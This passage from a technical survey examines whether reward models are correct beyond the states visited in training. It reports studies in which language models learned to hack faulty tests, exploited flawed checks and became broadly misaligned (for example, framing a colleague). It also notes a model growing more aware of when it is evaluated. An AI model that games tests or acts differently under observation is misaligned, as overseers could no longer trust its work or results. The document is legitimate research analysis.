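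The reward in the example fails visited-state correctness. The states the policy visited are the answers scored during reinforcement learning, and the reward model is wrong about many of them, although it is right about nearly all the answers that people compared.

### Testing reward models on new prompts

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which came from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones. Other prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several correct answers, and the reward model should score all of them above any wrong answer without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

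Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor, RewardBench. The best model averaged 84.1 across six subjects but scored only 66.3 on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The 20-point drop overstates the effect of new prompts, because RewardBench 2 has three wrong answers per prompt instead of one. A reward model that beats each wrong answer 90% of the time, independently, beats all three only 73% of the time, so the new format alone could account for 17 points. Malik and colleagues also chose harder material.

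These scores are evidence of how well a reward model ranks answers to unfamiliar prompts. They are weak evidence that it will be correct in deployment, because the answers came from 20 language models and some people, whereas a trained policy writes its own kind of answer and has learned to score well. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. Malik and colleagues report that their benchmark is a helpful guide for training, but that a reward model built from a different family of language models than the policy can give much worse results, even if its benchmark score is higher.

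Measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers avoids the mismatch. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports accuracy separately for answers from the policy before reinforcement learning and answers from a standard dataset. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measures the reward throughout training. A judge model estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, received this estimate as its reward. The researchers compared all 25,600 rewards in each run with an answer key that the judge had never seen.

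Throughout the 100 training steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the share of answers that were correct. Overoptimization would have pushed the reward above that share. This result is good evidence against the idea that a reward model must become inaccurate as the policy changes, though 100 steps with a small model is a short test. The rewards were not exactly the intended ones, so they failed the strict test of visited-state correctness. An average can also mask excess reward for wrong answers if the judge gives enough right answers too little. But if the policy had been learning to produce answers that the judge rewarded too highly, the gap should have changed.

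The reward's accuracy had a limited effect on what the policy learned. The algorithm compared eight answers to the same question, and in 57% of cases the answers were all right or all wrong. In those cases, the reward gave the policy almost no useful information, however accurate it was.

### Training only on correct answers

A reward model's mistakes can explain bad behaviour after training, so testing whether correct rewards are enough requires removing those mistakes. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on simple programming problems. Each prompt included several test cases, one of which was wrong, so a correct program failed that test. To pass them all, the model had to add a special case for the wrong test. The researchers called this special case a hack.

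The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and said it would otherwise receive no reward. It still wrote mostly honest programs, but hacked in 28% of its answers. The researchers then generated ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and discarded any problem that had only hacks. A second language model judged which answers were hacks. The researchers also looked through many of the answers themselves and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.

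Finally, the researchers deleted the instruction to pass the tests and trained GPT-4o-mini to give the selected answers in response to the ordinary request. The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems from the same source. When they trained on honest answers but left the instruction in place, the model hacked less often than before.

The reasoning that the model wrote before each program probably explains the result. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one test was wrong. In one passage, the model considered adding a condition to get around the faulty test, but it then wrote a correct program. Training made every token of the selected text more likely, including those in which the model considered cheating. On new problems, the trained model was more likely to consider a hack, and it sometimes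 wrote one.

Selecting answers for training works like giving a reward of 1 to an honest program and 0 to a hack. On the final programs, this reward was correct in every visited state, as far as the researchers could tell. It would also have given 0 to the hacks that the trained model wrote in testing. The reward therefore met deployment correctness too, apart from any mistakes by the judge, and the failure came from what the model learned from correct scores. In the corridor, by contrast, reward A was wrong in the cell where the agent ended up.

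If the reasoning counts as well as the program, some of the visited states had the wrong reward. It is easier to tell right outputs from right reasons here than in the corridor, because the training record contains the reasoning as text. A judge could have rejected every answer that mentioned getting around a test. This would have changed the training data, but nobody has shown that it would have prevented the increase in hacking.

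Readers of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* objected, among other things, that the judge may have missed some hacks. The researchers replied that they had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, in which the model picked one of two programs and nobody had to judge which was the hack. This is a good answer, and the set of 146 examples is small enough for others to check.

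Another reader suspected that filtering had changed the mix of problems. Problems that are easy to hack would drop out, leaving examples in which the model talks about hacks on problems that are hard to hack. Generating ten answers per problem reduces this effect, since one honest answer is enough to keep a problem. A third reader observed that filtering creates a difference between training and testing in any case. Although the problems came from the same distribution, the training answers contain no hacks, while the tested model is free to write them.

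The most important missing experiment is to train on the programs without the reasoning. If hacking still increased, the reasoning could not be the whole cause. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be a valuable test. They did test whether the cause was subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that has no visible connection with it. Subliminal learning tends to be strong only when the model that wrote the text and the model trained on it share a base model, so they used GPT-4o-mini's answers to train other models. GPT-4o hacked more after this training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini hacked less, but they had started with high rates and still hacked more than when they were trained with the instruction left in. Subliminal learning therefore doesn't explain the whole effect.

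Turner saw the result as support for his view that a reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. One commenter replied that training strengthens whatever makes the rewarded text more likely, which may not be the computation that originally produced the text. The experiment can't show which view is right, because it measured only what the models wrote.

The training states were also unusual. The model wrote its answers after one prompt and learned to give them after another, so it trained on combinations of prompt and reasoning that it would seldom have produced by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same prompt for both. Azarbal and colleagues say their mechanism is "almost certainly not" why leading models hack today. Their experiment is a counterexample to the claim that correct labels are enough, but it doesn't show how often correct labels fail.

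### Training that rewards exploits

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) studied the opposite case, in which the reward was wrong on states visited during training. The models trained on programming tasks with flawed automatic checks and earned reward by exploiting the flaws. According to a later replication, the models that learned to exploit the checks also behaved badly in tests unrelated to programming.

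This is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues introduced the term earlier in 2025, after they fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also became more likely to express hostility to humans in other conversations. The training data contained no such hostility.

In other experiments, models generalized to exploits closer to the training data. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning a model to exploit tasks where this did little harm raised its rate of successful exploitation on tasks where it did serious harm from 28% to 78%. The tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, which probably made generalization easier. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, two models fine-tuned on examples of exploits each found about 35% of the exploits in a test set of 13 new types when the prompt told them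 to look for exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in less than 5%.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeats the study with open models, because Anthropic's models and training environments are not public. The researchers, working at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, used two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS. They built three known flaws into the checks on a set of programming problems. In some cases, the prompt told the models about the flaws and instructed them not to exploit them. Other models learned about the flaws from about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts. The researchers also ran a version with both the prompt and the documents by mistake.

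They then ran six tests of misaligned behaviour on each model. The table gives the highest rates they report for models that had learned to exploit the checks.

| Source of knowledge about the flaws | Models that learned to exploit them | Highest average over six tests | Highest rate on the "Frame Colleague" test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | all four, in most settings | 6.4% | 27% |
| Synthetic documents | both Olmo models | 12.8% | 65% |
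| Both | all four | 14.8% | 71% |

One test, Frame Colleague, accounts for most of these averages. Its 71% contributes nearly 12 of the 14.8 points. Golechha and colleagues conclude that exploitation, unlike broad misalignment, was consistent.

The best comparison is with models trained the same way, except that the flaws no longer worked. Those models earned nothing from exploits, so the reward was correct on visited states, at least with respect to these three flaws. Olmo 32B trained on synthetic documents was significantly more misaligned when the flaws worked. The difference was less clear for the smaller Olmo, because even the model trained without working flaws became slightly more misaligned. In the version with both sources of knowledge, GPT-OSS 120B learned to exploit the checks and became less misaligned.

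The synthetic documents are another possible cause of the misalignment. Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B were already more misaligned after training on them, before reinforcement learning, although Anthropic had found no such effect. The researchers also chose the version of each model from just after exploitation peaked for most of the results.

The researchers could tell that the reward was wrong in training because they had planted the flaws and could count how often each model used them. The misalignment tests could not show whether the reward was correct in deployment, because a rule that scores programs assigns no value to a decision about whether to frame a colleague. That value would have to come from a separate judgement.

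Golechha and colleagues also found that some of their models reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then wrote an exploit. This happened more often with a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, though they tested this in only a few runs. These exploits are a practical obstacle to rewarding good reasoning, because a judge who approved answers by reading the reasoning would have approved many of them.

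### The same answers with a different prompt

Because the prompt is part of the state, a designer can change the state in which a model learns an answer without changing the answer or its score. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used this to reduce the harm from flawed training data. They edited each training prompt to request the flaw, for example by asking for code that works only on the given test case. They then fine-tuned the model on the unchanged answers and tested it without the request.

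| Task | Training answers | Were the answers right for the original prompts? | Unwanted behaviour in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Code that passes only the visible test | No | Passing the visible test and failing hidden ones |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | High scores for all reviews that mention ambiance, low scores for all others | Yes, because the researchers kept only reviews that fit this pattern | Wrong scores when the pattern is reversed |
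| Arithmetic | Praise for the user's solution, which is always correct, and then a full solution | Yes, unless the praise counts against them | Agreeing with incorrect solutions |
| Replies to online posts | Persuasive but abusive replies | No | Abusive replies |

The two tasks with right answers are underspecified, like the maze with the yellow line. The rule "the user is correct" fit every arithmetic example, so the model could not learn from the data when to disagree.

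The instructions reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four tasks. In the programming task, where every training answer was an exploit, two of the four instructions made the model write correct programs more often than it had before training. Unrelated instructions, such as a request not to use a particular programming language, worked much worse, so using different prompts in training and testing does not fully explain the benefit. Small changes in wording could matter. In the arithmetic task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

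Under the three definitions, the instruction changes the intended reward. Code that passes only one test is a bad answer to a request for a working program, but a good answer to a request for such code. Adding the instruction can therefore make previously wrong data correct on the visited states. But the ordinary prompts used in deployment now never occur in training, so the training record does not limit how the model behaves after them. The method relies on the model learning to write such code only when instructed to.

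Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found similar results for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on exploits of flawed scoring, and on unpopular tastes in art and music. Each made the model more broadly misaligned. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training prompt greatly reduced this effect, although the model still learned the narrow behaviour. It is harder to argue that this instruction made the training answers correct, since few people who ask for an evil assistant would intend it to recommend unpopular music.

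Tan and colleagues suggest instead that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so training doesn't have to change the model's general character as much. Two experiments support the idea that the meaning of the instruction matters. In the first, an instruction that described the code's hidden errors worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention them did not. In the second, the researchers taught a model to associate the name Bob with Spanish. An instruction that relied on such an association worked only after this training.

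Azarbal and colleagues changed the prompt in the opposite direction. Their model wrote honest answers when instructed to hack, and was then trained to give those answers to an ordinary request. This training made it more likely to hack. Wichers and colleagues trained a model to give dishonest answers to prompts that requested dishonesty, and it became less likely to hack than when it was trained without that request. A designer who knew only whether the final answers were right would have wrongly predicted that Azarbal's model would hack less, and would have had no reason to expect different results from the two versions of Wichers's training.

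Both papers on inoculation used fine-tuning on fixed examples. The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. Anthropic's study reported that models became less misaligned when the training prompt presented exploitation as acceptable. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six versions of the prompt, ranging from asking it not to exploit the checks to asking it to do so. The model learned to exploit them under every prompt, soonest when asked to and latest when asked not to. But on two of the misalignment tests, it was most misaligned after training with prompts that asked for or permitted exploitation. A reader pointed out that this appears to conflict with Anthropic's result, but also that the rates were low and the margins of error wide. The replication used one small model and a setting that the researchers later found tends to produce less misalignment. It does not confirm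 Anthropic's finding for open models, but it does not refute it either.

Results may differ partly because some models ignore the instruction. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually protected better against it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often failed to produce the behaviour, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests. It also reports that, among ten rewordings tested, asking for a "villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

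Even a successful instruction may leave the model able to produce the behaviour. Tan and colleagues' protected models still became broadly misaligned when a test prompt included "You write insecure code", a sentence absent from training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring the behaviour back more strongly when they put the network into an internal state similar to its state during training. This similarity predicted the behaviour better than similarity of wording did, although the study covered only two behaviours in one family of models and did not establish the cause. A designer who tests such a model with ordinary prompts may therefore find nothing wrong, and comparing the wording of new prompts with the training prompts is an unreliable way to find the ones that will bring the behaviour back.

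## Methods for testing a reward beyond the visited states

The training record contains no judgements about states the agent never visited, so testing the reward in those states requires another source of information. One possible source is a person's opinion of behaviour that has not happened yet.

### Asking people about imagined behaviour

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) built ReQueST, a system that generates behaviour for people to judge before an agent acts on the learned reward. A program first takes random actions in the training environment and learns a model of which situations are plausible and what each action leads to. The system uses this model to generate short trajectories. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels. Their average prediction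 is the reward model. The cycle repeats until the person is satisfied, and an agent then uses the learned reward to plan its actions.

The program looks for the trajectory τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where p(τ) is how plausible the trajectory is, λ is the weight given to plausibility, and J(τ) is how useful a label would be. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J:

- The networks disagree about the trajectory, so a label will probably change the reward model.
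- The predicted reward is very high, which may be a mistake that an agent would exploit.
- The predicted reward is very low, so the label tests whether the model recognizes danger.
- The trajectory is unlike anything the person has labelled so far.

In one experiment, an agent moves around a square that contains a goal and a trap. In training, it starts in the lower left corner and rarely comes near the trap. In deployment, it starts in the upper right corner, and the trap lies on its way to the goal. Reward models trained only on real behaviour from the training environment detected none of the trap, and the agents that used them failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

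The invented trajectories also exposed a mistake like the one in reward A. The first examples showed neutral states near the start and good ones further up and to the right, so the reward model predicted that going past the goal would be good too. The program therefore generated trips to the upper right corner. Labeling these trips "neutral" corrected the model before any agent had acted on it.

This experiment was an easy test of the method because the program could place the agent anywhere in the square. Reddy and colleagues describe it as a sanity check in which implausible jumps should work best. In another experiment, the labelled images showed the digits 5 to 9 and the deployment images showed 0 to 4, but the image generator had been trained on all ten digits. A program whose model of the corridor ended at cell 5 couldn't generate a query about cell 7.

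In a car-racing game, where each state is an image, ReQueST did best when it generated only realistic trajectories. Unrealistic ones were hard to interpret. The game had no shift between training and deployment, but ReQueST still did better than learning from real driving, which was less varied and rarely left the road. In the navigation and digit tasks, its advantage depended on a shift. When Reddy and colleagues tested the models from those tasks in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than learning from real behaviour, and sometimes worse.

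All these experiments used programs that knew the true reward in place of people. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that a real person may be unable to judge behaviour in a long and complicated task, such as managing a public transport system.

### Searching for situations in which a reward fails

After writing a reward, designers can look for environments where it leads to bad behaviour. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) automates this search. The system treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, as in Inverse Reward Design, and chooses which environment to show the designer next. The designer writes a reward that works there, the system updates its estimate of the intended reward, and the process repeats.

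The system chooses the environment M with the largest expected information gain,

H(w*) − E[H(w*) after the designer's answer on M],

where w* is the intended reward and H = −Σ p log₂ p measures the system's uncertainty about it in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question is worth one bit if both answers are equally likely beforehand.

In the earlier example, Alice's reward for a map of dirt and grass left the robot with three candidates for her intended reward. Two of them, each with a probability of 49%, differed only in whether lava was worth −10 or +10. The third, at 2%, treated grass like dirt. Another map of dirt and grass could only help to separate the third candidate from the other two, which would provide at most 0.14 bits of information. A map with a shortcut through lava and a longer route on dirt would provide almost a full bit, because Alice would take the dirt route under the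 −10 candidate and the shortcut under either of the others. The system would therefore show Alice the lava map.

He and Dragan tested this with a simulated car that had to merge into the left-hand lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, including progress and distance from other vehicles. There were about 274,000 development environments and 91,000 deployment environments, too many for a designer to check by hand. At each step, the system compared 500 candidate rewards in 64 randomly chosen environments. This required solving about 32,000 planning problems and took four minutes.

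With simulated designers, the method produced better rewards than choosing environments at random or by how crowded they were. In one useful environment, the car being tested crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. A designer who tested only heavy traffic would have missed this crash.

He and Dragan also asked 14 robotics experts from their institution to design rewards. The researchers had no true reward to compare these with, so they counted violations of seven rules, such as those against collisions and speeding. The new method led to the fewest violations on average. In several of the environments it proposed, the car narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any rules, so a search for rule violations would not have found these cases.

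The method depends on the set of development environments. In this experiment, the other cars' positions varied over a narrower range in deployment than in development, so the designers could in principle have met every kind of deployment situation in advance. He and Dragan say the method works best under this condition and could still fail unexpectedly if deployment is drastically different. They also assume that some choice of weights produces the right behaviour in every environment.

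### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Researchers often test a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how this can mislead. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent correctly goes to A. If A becomes unreachable in deployment, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

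They propose comparing the reward functions directly, with a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes any shaping by replacing each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the tester chooses. Two rewards that differ only by shaping become identical. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two results over a chosen set of steps, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

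D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they are equivalent and 1 if they are opposite. It depends on their correlation, so multiplying either reward by ten doesn't change it.

Suppose that the agent in the corridor receives a cell's reward on entering it. The formula for C then reduces to subtracting the average reward. If the tester gives all eight cells equal weight, the correlation between R* and reward A is 0 and the distance is 0.71. If the tester includes only cells 1 to 5, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0, which shows only visited-state correctness.

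Gleave and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated maze where an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one distant state, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured its distance from the true reward using steps from a randomly moving agent, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They also trained new policies on each reward and recorded the policies' average true reward in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

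| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixture | True reward, original maze | True reward, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from numerical scores | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from an expert, using states | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
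| Learned from an expert, using states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance predicted good policies even in the new maze, whichever steps the researchers used. But with random or expert steps, Mirage looked more accurate than any of the learned rewards, even though the policies trained on it were among the worst. Only the mixture of expert and random steps revealed the problem, because the expert often led the agent around the wall and the random moves then took it away from the goal. Someone who doesn't know where a reward is wrong can't be sure that a particular mixture will reach those states.

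The agents trained alongside the two rewards learned from an expert scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, but new agents trained on the finished rewards did very badly, a pattern also seen in the HalfCheetah experiment.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of the best policy under a reward R is at most

16K ‖R*‖ D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R*‖ measures the overall size of the intended reward. The number K plays the same part as the frequency ratio C in the earlier bounds. No step may be more than K times as common under the best policies for R or R* as in the coverage distribution. For the corridor, with eight cells and three actions, giving equal weight to every combination of cell, action and next cell guarantees that K is at most 192. If γ is 0.9 and D is 0.01, the bound is about 307 times the size of the reward. This is useless in the corridor, where no policy can lose more than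 20 in total. The bound does hold for environments the agent has never been in, provided that the coverage distribution includes the steps that occur there.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticize EPIC because its bound covers only optimal policies, whereas training usually stops short of an optimum. Their own family of measures, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), takes the effects of actions in a particular environment into account. One version chooses any policy π, works out the value V(s) of each state under that policy, and replaces each reward with

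c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is the state that action a leads to. It then divides the result by its overall size and measures how far apart the two rewards are.

In the three-state shaping example, let π be the policy that takes the detour from X through Y to Z, and let γ = 0.5. Under the original reward, V(X) = 5 and V(Y) = 10. Under the shaped reward, V(X) = 3 and V(Y) = −10.

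| Step | Original reward | After standardizing | Shaped reward | After standardizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to Z | 4 | 4 − 5 + 0 = −1 | 2 | 2 − 3 + 0 = −1 |
| X to Y | 0 | 0 − 5 + 5 = 0 | 8 | 8 − 3 − 5 = 0 |
| Y to Z | 10 | 10 − 10 + 0 = 0 | −10 | −10 + 10 + 0 = 0 |

The results are identical, so the distance is 0. If the original reward for going directly from X to Z were 6 instead of 4, the first result would be +1, which is as far from −1 as possible after dividing by size. The direct route would then be better than the detour.

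Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance guarantees small regret no matter how a policy is optimized, and that a large distance means some policies would have large regret. Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no measure can guarantee the second result in every environment. For example, if the next state is always random regardless of what the agent does, a policy loses nothing by following a wrong reward for states. STARC avoids this problem by measuring the distance in one environment at a time.

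The result applies only to that environment, though. Rewards P and Q, from the robot pushing a box, have a STARC distance of 0 on the level floor, where pushing earns 1 on average under both. On the sloping floor, their best policies differ and the distance is positive. A tester therefore has to know what actions will do in deployment, not just in training. EPIC can detect the difference between P and Q without this knowledge, but it may also count differences that don't matter in the actual environment.

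Both measures require a known intended reward to test correctness, so they are most useful for checking learning methods on benchmarks where researchers wrote R* themselves. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) states that calculating EPIC exactly requires the reward of every possible step, which is feasible only in small environments. In larger ones, researchers estimate it from samples.

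If the true reward R* is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models that are close to each other, because methods that reach similar results are more likely to be right. This argument is weaker if all the models learned from the same visited states, since they may share mistakes in other states.

### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

People who can't write down R* may still be able to say which of two outcomes they prefer. Muslimani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such preferences in a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, or gambles between trajectories, and the reward function ranks the same ones by their average total reward. The score is based on a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

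τ = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂)).

N is the number of pairs, C is the number that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of ties in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, respectively.

Suppose again that the agent in the corridor earns reward only for the cell where it stops. The designer ranks four outcomes, one of which is a 50% chance of stopping in cell 5 and a 50% chance of stopping in cell 7.

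| Outcome | Designer's rank | R* | Reward A | R* with −5 in cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in cell 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop in cell 6 | 2 (tied) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble on cells 5 and 7 | 2 (tied) | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Stop in cell 7 | 4 | −1 | 1 | −5 |
| Coefficient | | 1 | 0 | 0.91 |

Reward A orders one of the six pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so its score is 0. In the last column, the reward orders five pairs correctly and reverses none, but it separates a pair that the designer tied, so the score is 5 / √(5 × 6) = 0.91. If the designer had ranked only stops in cells 1 to 5, reward A would have scored 1.

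A high rank correlation between the reward and the designer's preferences can hide the most important mistake. Suppose a reward ranks 100 ordinary trajectories correctly but gives its highest score to one that the designer considers the worst of all. Only 100 of the 5,050 pairs are in the wrong order, so Kendall's coefficient is 0.96, but an agent that maximizes the reward will still choose the worst trajectory. The designer should therefore look at the pairs in the wrong order, especially those that include the trajectory with the highest reward.

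*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) studies the score as an aid for people adjusting a reward by hand. It uses this score because other measures require the true reward or don't give the gradual feedback that helps with small revisions. It also introduces Soft-TAC, a version for training reward models, and proves that the best reward under Soft-TAC agrees with human preferences even if the preference data are noisy. However, people can rank only a limited number of trajectories, and agreement on those doesn't show how the reward ranks the rest.

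### Training where the agent loses most

Designers can also choose training situations that leave fewer states unvisited. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can do badly at the intended goal by pursuing some other goal. Such levels may be so rare that ordinary training neglects them.

For example, a mouse might earn 1 for reaching some cheese and 0 otherwise. The cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of training mazes and elsewhere in the other 1%. A mouse that always runs to the corner, and misses the cheese whenever it is elsewhere, earns 0.99 on average, while a mouse that always finds the cheese earns 1. If training stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best average, it may stop with the mouse that runs to the corner. If the cheese is always elsewhere in deployment, that mouse earns 0. The rarer such mazes are in training,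 the smaller the difference between the two mice's average training rewards.

Minimax regret scores each policy by its average regret on the mix of levels that is worst for that policy. For the mouse that runs to the corner, the worst mix contains only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the mouse's regret on that mix is 1. The mouse that always finds the cheese has a regret of 0 on every mix. A policy that scores within 0.01 of the best therefore has a regret of at most 0.01 on any mix of the available levels, including the deployment mix. This bound does not depend on how often mazes with the cheese outside the corner occurred in the original training set.

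Choosing the levels with the lowest reward might fill training with mazes where walls block the mouse from the cheese. Regret in those mazes is 0, so minimax regret does not select them.

A program searches for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The program has to estimate regret because the best possible score is usually unknown. One estimate is the agent's highest score so far on a level minus its current average score there.

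The researchers tested training sets with no distinguishing levels and with shares from 0.001% to 10%. In the maze with cheese in the corner and in a game with keys and chests, ordinary training led to goal misgeneralization until the share reached about 10%, whereas 2% was enough to prevent it in CoinRun. In the corner maze, every regret-based method worked at 1%. The most advanced method worked in all three environments at every positive share tested, but it used the exact best possible score for each level, which wouldn't be available in most real tasks.

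The same search method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests when it used estimated regret. The distinguishing levels contained few chests, so the agent rarely got a high score by chance, and the program underestimated the agent's regret on those levels. When the training set contained no distinguishing levels, success depended on whether the program could create some by editing other levels.

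The guarantee also assumes that the reward is right in the distinguishing levels, but the paper acknowledges that real rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases. If the designer used reward A in the corridor, an agent that stopped in cell 7 would have no regret under A, so the program would not correct it. Minimax regret is a remedy for an agent that learns the wrong goal from a correct reward, but it can't detect an error in the reward itself.

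### Broader training for language models

In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Seth Herd (2026) proposes training advanced language models on more types of decisions and presenting those decisions in more contexts. The new examples might cover whether to evade human control, what to do with an opportunity to run the world, and how the system should think about itself and its goals. Ordinary training might leave out these decisions, and a mistake in them could be very serious.

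A model can't safely be trained on real opportunities to take over the world, so the training has to use invented situations. Herd warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. A commenter on *Broadening the training set for alignment* said that Anthropic seemed to have trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 in much this way, and that the model had become more aware of when it was being evaluated. Herd had assumed the greater awareness had another cause, but agreed with the commenter and thought this was very bad news. The exchange is informal and doesn't establish what caused the change. If the commenter is right, the training may have added states that look like tests instead of the real decisions that Herd wanted to cover.

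Another commenter described measurement, or the "hold out" set, as the whole hard part. A held-out set is a set of examples that developers keep out of training and use for testing. If developers invent these examples the same way they invent the training examples, good results may show only that the model behaves well in invented situations.

### Keeping more than one candidate reward

If several rewards fit the training record equally well, a system can keep more than one and look for situations where they disagree. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested this on the game of the same name. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right end, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin in random places. The agent received no rewards there but recorded what it saw in the first 50 steps.

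A program called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two rewards. For another agent, a person would look at one typical image from each candidate and say which showed the intended goal, and the agent then trained on the chosen reward for 100,000 steps.

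They tested each agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right, with and without jumping | 55.5% |
| Trained only with the coin at the right-hand end | 59.1% |
| Average of both candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| Candidate reward chosen by a person | 71.7% |

With so many levels, the sampling error is less than half a percentage point, though results might vary more between training runs. The agent using the chosen reward also turned back for a coin in a level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. This is good evidence that it was pursuing the coin. It still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the overall figures don't show how many of those misses were due to a lack of skill.

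ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it found the two candidates or how often it would find the right one in another game. Armstrong and colleagues call the general approach diversification, which means training several models that all fit the known examples but rely on different features. A related method penalizes the models for making similar predictions on new, unlabelled data. This works only if one of the candidates is close to the intended reward.

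Averaging helped in CoinRun because an agent can usually get the coin and then reach the right-hand end. It would not help if the candidates conflicted, as they did over lava in Alice's example.

The person's choice between two images showed which reward was right on levels with the coin elsewhere, which is information about R* that the training record did not contain. One choice was enough because the program had already reduced the possibilities to two. The researchers say that they used no new reward information from the test levels, but this is true only of the scores the agent received.

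### Which kind of correctness each method tests

The methods differ in what a designer has to know or choose beforehand.

| Method | Needs a known intended reward? | Needs a chosen set of situations? | What it tests or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | No, but needs reliable judges | Yes, those its model can generate | Enlarges the set of scored states |
| Assisted reward design | No, but needs a designer's revisions | Yes, the development environments | Tests behaviour in selected environments |
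| EPIC | Yes | Yes, the coverage distribution | All-state correctness, up to shaping and scale, if coverage is complete |
| STARC | Yes | Yes, one environment and its dynamics | Whether two rewards rank all policies alike there |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | No, but needs a person's ranking | Yes, the ranked trajectories | Agreement on those trajectories |
| Minimax regret | Needs a correct reward on every level it uses | Yes, the available levels | Enlarges the visited set |
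| Several candidate rewards | No, but one candidate must be close to it | Yes, unlabelled examples from deployment | Chooses between rewards that fit the training record |

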